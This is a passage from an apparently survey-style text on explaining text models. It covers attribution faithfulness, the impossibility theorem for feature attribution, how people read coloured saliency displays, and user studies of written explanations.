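*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Lertvittayakumjorn, 2023), a survey, already covered quality measures built on ChatGPT and GPT-4. A model that writes out its reasons may be easier to understand, but those reasons need testing against its ratings too.

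#### Right for the wrong reason

Agreement with human error marks measures plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Fomicheva and colleagues say the competition was meant to explore plausibility. Plausibility and faithfulness coincide only if the model judges translations the way people do, and an explanation should help to find out whether it does.

Suppose a quality model lowers its rating whenever "withdrawal" appears, because the word was common in bad translations during training. For the sentence about the Serbian troops, a faithful explanation marks "withdrawal", as all three annotators did. The test doesn't reveal that the model would also penalise a correct use of the word, but putting "withdrawal" into a good translation would.

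A faithful explanation can also fail the test. In an example from Poerner and colleagues, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them about electronics. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, and one explanation method marked it. The human annotator didn't, since a surname doesn't indicate the topic. Similarly, LIME could have scored below chance for Russian–German because its explanations didn't match the model, or because the model based its ratings on the wrong words.

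Basu and Chakraborty tested three language models and found that the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with human-marked words was below 0.04 in absolute value. Their sample was large enough to detect a strong relationship, but it could have missed a weak one.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what scores that add up can reveal. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output would respond if one input changed slightly, such as whether it would rise or fall. The user sees only the attribution. The theorem has these conditions:

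- The scores are complete, so they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline.
- The scores are linear in a specific sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
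- The model could be any of a rich family of functions, including ones that behave in the way being tested within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough to meet the last. Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

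Specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination of the two.

For example, two essay graders whose only input is length both give 0 points to an empty essay and 60 to a five-page one, so completeness requires length to get an attribution score of +60 in both. The first grader adds 12 points per page. The second rises to 70 at four pages and then subtracts 10 for each further page, so a sixth page lowers its grade but raises the first grader's. The proof generalises this by adjusting the model between the baseline and the actual input until the attribution score takes any desired value.

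#### How much it rules out

The theorem is about guarantees over a whole family of models. It rules out concluding from a positive score alone that more of the input would raise the prediction, or from a zero score alone that the input doesn't matter. The scores can still be informative, and for a linear model they reveal its behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't affect a breakdown used only to explain the difference from the baseline.

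Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained text, and only one task, predicting the age of shellfish, was regression.

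Words don't quite fit the theorem, because a word is either present or absent. The same problem still arises. Here are the ratings from the small model and from another made-up model:

| Words present | Small model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| "great" | 70 | 40 |
| "not" | 50 | 20 |
| "not great" | 40 | 40 |

For "not great", both models give Shapley values of +5 for "great" and −15 for "not", but deleting "great" raises the rating by 10 points in the small model and lowers it by 20 points in the other. A reader couldn't tell from the Shapley values alone whether deleting "great" would raise or lower the rating.

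Hidden features show a similar gap. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of steering, or changing a feature's activation. For a linear probe, the scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects and about zero with their direction. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction. The difference between share and sensitivity may explain this, since a feature's share changes sign when the feature is below its average, but the effect of increasing the feature doesn't. In Nadaf's reward models, even the top-ranked components differed between contributions and patching effects.

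*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate limit for strongly correlated inputs. Retrained copies of a model may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so no single complete ranking can match every copy. If "great" and "superb" usually appear together, their order of importance may change after retraining even if both explanations are faithful.

#### Asking the model directly

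Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer to the theorem is to define the task and query the model. To find out whether small changes to one input affect the output, one can try n random values within the range. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, a range of width δ contains an effect of at least ε, and the model is otherwise flat there, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

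With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms when the model has no effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

For text, some direct questions take much less computation to answer. Finding out whether deleting "not" would raise a rating takes one extra run of the model and gives an exact answer. Checking whether any one-word replacement would raise it takes a run for every candidate word at every position, which is five million runs for a 100-word review and a 50,000-word vocabulary.

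## How people read coloured text

Most explanations of text models show readers the text with its words coloured by score. The colours can mislead even when the scores match what the model computes, because the software has to convert each score into a shade and the reader has to estimate the score from that shade.

### From scores to colours

Scores that can be positive or negative need a two-sided scale, with one colour for words that raise the prediction, another for words that lower it, and white for zero. Blue and orange are safer than green and red, which many colour-blind people can't tell apart. A word with score s gets colour intensity |s|/M, where M is the absolute score shown at full colour.

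White has to stay at a score of zero. Suppose the word scores in an essay run from −2 to +10 points and the software spreads the colours evenly over that range, from full orange to full blue. White then falls at the midpoint, +4, and a word that adds 1 point appears in half-strength orange, as though it lowered the grade.

The choice of M matters just as much. Many tools use the largest score in the text, so every text contains at least one word in full colour. The alternative is one value of M for all texts. Here are two essays under both rules:

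| Essay | Word | Score in points | Intensity, scaled per essay | Intensity, scaled across essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "incoherent" | −20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | "moreover" | +5 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | "moreover" | +0.2 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | "perhaps" | −0.1 | 50% | 0.5% |

When colours are scaled separately for each essay, a word worth 0.2 points looks as strong as one worth 20. "Moreover" looks four times as strong in the second essay as in the first, although its effect there is 25 times smaller. Scaling per essay is fine for finding the most important words in one essay, but comparing essays requires a common scale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used a common scale, dividing every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in its data.

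On a common scale, one extreme score makes all the other words paler. If a single word in the collection scores 60 points, "incoherent" fades to a third of full colour and most other words turn white. Clipping avoids this by giving full colour to every score beyond a limit, such as 20 points. Words that score 20 and 60 points then look the same, so the display should mark clipped words and print their scores.

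#### Merging word pieces

Models often split a word into several tokens, and the software has to merge their scores before it can colour the word. Suppose "unconvincing" is split into "un" with −6 points, "convinc" with +2 and "ing" with 0. The sum is −4, the average is −1.3, and the maximum is +2, which has the wrong sign.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces suits Shapley values and integrated gradients because it preserves the total. Taking the maximum, as *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) does, makes more sense for scores that are never negative, such as the norm of a gradient. Adding up norms would favour rare words because they split into more pieces. Occlusion needs neither rule, since one can remove the whole word at once.

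The choice between taking the maximum and the sum of token scores doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) merged token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with both methods. This is reassuring for rankings, but not for a display that shows scores in points or dollars.

### What to print beside the colours

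Colours show proportions, and a regression explanation is about an amount. The display should therefore state the unit, the reference value, the total and whatever the scores leave unassigned. For an essay, that could be:

- Predicted grade: 72 points
- Average essay, used as the reference: 60 points
- Words that raise the grade: +21 points
- Words that lower the grade: −11 points
- Not assigned to any word: +2 points

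Without the last line, a reader would assume that the words account for the full 12-point difference.

The subtotals also include words too pale to see. A hundred words worth 0.2 points each add as much as one word worth 20, but on the common scale above they would all look white. Interactive displays can reduce this problem or make it worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) coloured words by a language model's uncertainty, and let readers hover over a word to see its exact value or set a threshold below which words stayed uncoloured. In a regression display, such a threshold would reduce clutter but could hide words that together account for most of the prediction.

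### Long words look more important

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red, supposedly by a model that judges sentiment. They rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

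The shades were random and differed between participants. This let the researchers separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of its other properties, using a statistical model that also allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. They then repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and with 60 new English speakers and real integrated gradients. Colour had a significant effect in all three studies, but so did other things:

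| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Order in which sentences appeared | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
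| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suggest that the rise occurred because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words got lower ratings in long sentences and when surrounded by darker words. One participant counted four shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3. People who judge shades relative to each other will also have trouble with a shared scale, because they may treat the darkest word in a pale text as important.

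Colour still mattered far more than anything else. Its F statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, was 729 in the first study, compared with 4.2 for word length. The researchers show most effects as curves but give single estimates for capital letters in the German study. Converted to the seven-point scale, these are increases of about a quarter of a point for a capital first letter and about one point for full capitals, though the second estimate is very uncertain. With this many properties tested, some of the effects that appeared only once may be due to chance, so word length is the safest finding.

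Participants can read a colour correctly and still give a different rating because they don't believe it. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Their disbelief was reasonable because the colours were random, but it would be a problem with a real model. Models do sometimes rely on punctuation, and the explanation is meant to reveal when they do.

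#### Two attempted corrections

The third study also compared ordinary colouring with two alternatives. One replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same drawing area. This removed the effect of word length and lowered ratings overall by roughly 0.4 points.

The other alternative adjusted the colours. Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from their first study to predict how important each word would seem, and compared this with the prediction for the same shade on a neutral reference word. The software made a word paler if it would seem too important and darker if it would seem too unimportant. It went through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade also changes the rank of the others.

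With adjusted colours, ratings did not drift significantly as participants saw more sentences, but they didn't with ordinary colours in that study either, so this is weak evidence that the adjustment helped. The adjustment also replaced the old word-length effect with a different one and raised ratings by about 0.7 points. Neither alternative removed most of the other effects. In regression, adjusted colours may also give different shades to two words worth 5 points each, so a legend in points can't be right for both.

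Bars also have drawbacks. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 article abstracts each, with words marked by their attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colours and 1.75 with bars under the words. Bars also caused the most frustration. *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) found that adding marks near text slows down word recognition. These results are consistent with the bar-chart finding, because a display can be accurate and still unpleasant to use.

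The experts in the medical study rated the model's predicted probability as the most useful item, ahead of the coloured words. It scored above 4 under every kind of display.

### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues asked the same question about words in Wikipedia sentences, to find out whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw real SHAP values. Each person rated one word in each of 150 sentences.

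With random colours, the effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words were part of the same phrase. When they were, a darker word on the left made the next word seem more important. For example, a darker "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, as though its colour had spread. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important because of the contrast in colour. These effects were small, with F statistics of 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 581 for the word's own colour.

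With SHAP values instead of random ones, the pattern changed, and only neighbours on the right within the same phrase had a significant effect. They pulled the ratings of pale words towards their own colour and pushed those of moderately coloured words away from it. The researchers suspect the pattern changed because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related, while random values aren't. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words affect how people read a word's colour, but not of the direction of the effect. It would be hard to design a correction from these results, and Jacovi and colleagues didn't try one. They question whether explanations should use single words at all.

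### Letting people choose the pieces

Alternatively, people can group the words themselves. To test their grouping tool, CafGa, Boyle and colleagues first had ten people, six with machine-learning experience, use it to explain a language model's answers in five kinds of task. Four experts then compared these explanations with two automatic ones and chose the one that best informed them about the model's reasoning and correctness.

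People preferred the human grouping in 64% of comparisons, and the groupings from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, in 28% and 8%. The human grouping's advantage was largest for questions that required combining several facts. Sensible groups for these questions follow clauses, which an automatic method may cut in half.

The people who made the explanations also thought the tool helped them understand the model. Novices rated it 6.3 out of 7 for this and experienced users 5.8, although novices rated its ease of use only 3.0. But Boyle and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the model better. An expert may prefer a grouping because it resembles how a person would solve the task, but that isn't evidence that the model solved it that way. The tool does let users check a grouping with deletion and insertion curves.

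### Adding a written explanation

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that displays heat maps and two more technical analyses of a language model. A second model takes each picture and a summary of its data as input and generates an explanation in plain language.

Eighteen computer science students used it and answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experienced users 100%. The researchers conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. The study can't establish this, because nobody answered the questions without the explanations. The questions may have been easy. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which wasn't significant, but 18 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

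The students preferred interactive displays. They gave the heat map's ease of use a median rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study, even though the map had a written explanation beside it.

The explanations weren't always accurate either. An automatic check confirmed 87% to 92% of the factual claims about the heat maps, depending on the attribution method. The check compared the claims mainly with the scores, so a confirmed claim describes the heat map correctly but may still be wrong about the model.

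In a larger study, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared coloured words with written explanations from a fake-review detector, using 166 participants. Participants rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and decision support. The researchers had built these explanations around the cues that people use to spot fake reviews, such as a lack of personal detail. That makes them easy to follow, but it could also make a detector that relies on odd word statistics sound sensible.

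Fluency alone seems to add little information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model tried to predict another model's answers to altered questions, in place of a human reader. Among explanations based on attribution scores, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Rewriting the top-scoring evidence as fluent prose brought only very small gains.

Colours can also make people more trusting without making them more accurate. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Those who saw the model's uncertainty word by word agreed with it more often than those who saw none, but their answers were not reliably better. The colours showed uncertainty rather than attribution, so the effect may not apply to attribution colours.

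### Predicting the model's number

Asking people to predict what the model will do is a stricter test of their understanding. Very few studies have tried this with numeric output, and the closest ones lack either a numeric prediction or text. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the main human studies of this kind used tables and text classification.

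In the most similar text experiment, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. They saw explanations during training but not in the final test. No explanation method clearly improved their guesses. However, people who had seen the word weights of a simple linear model lowered its confidence further. Weights from a linear imitation of BERT also helped people manipulate BERT. Confidence is a number, like a predicted grade, so this suggests that a general list of influential words might help a writer raise the grade a model predicts.

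The best evidence on numeric predictions comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw a linear model that predicted flat prices from two or eight inputs, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, with or without its weights. They then guessed its predictions for new flats. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

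Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct a serious mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to that inflated price. The difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. If eight numbers can distract people, several hundred coloured words in a review may well do so too, but this would have to be tested with text.
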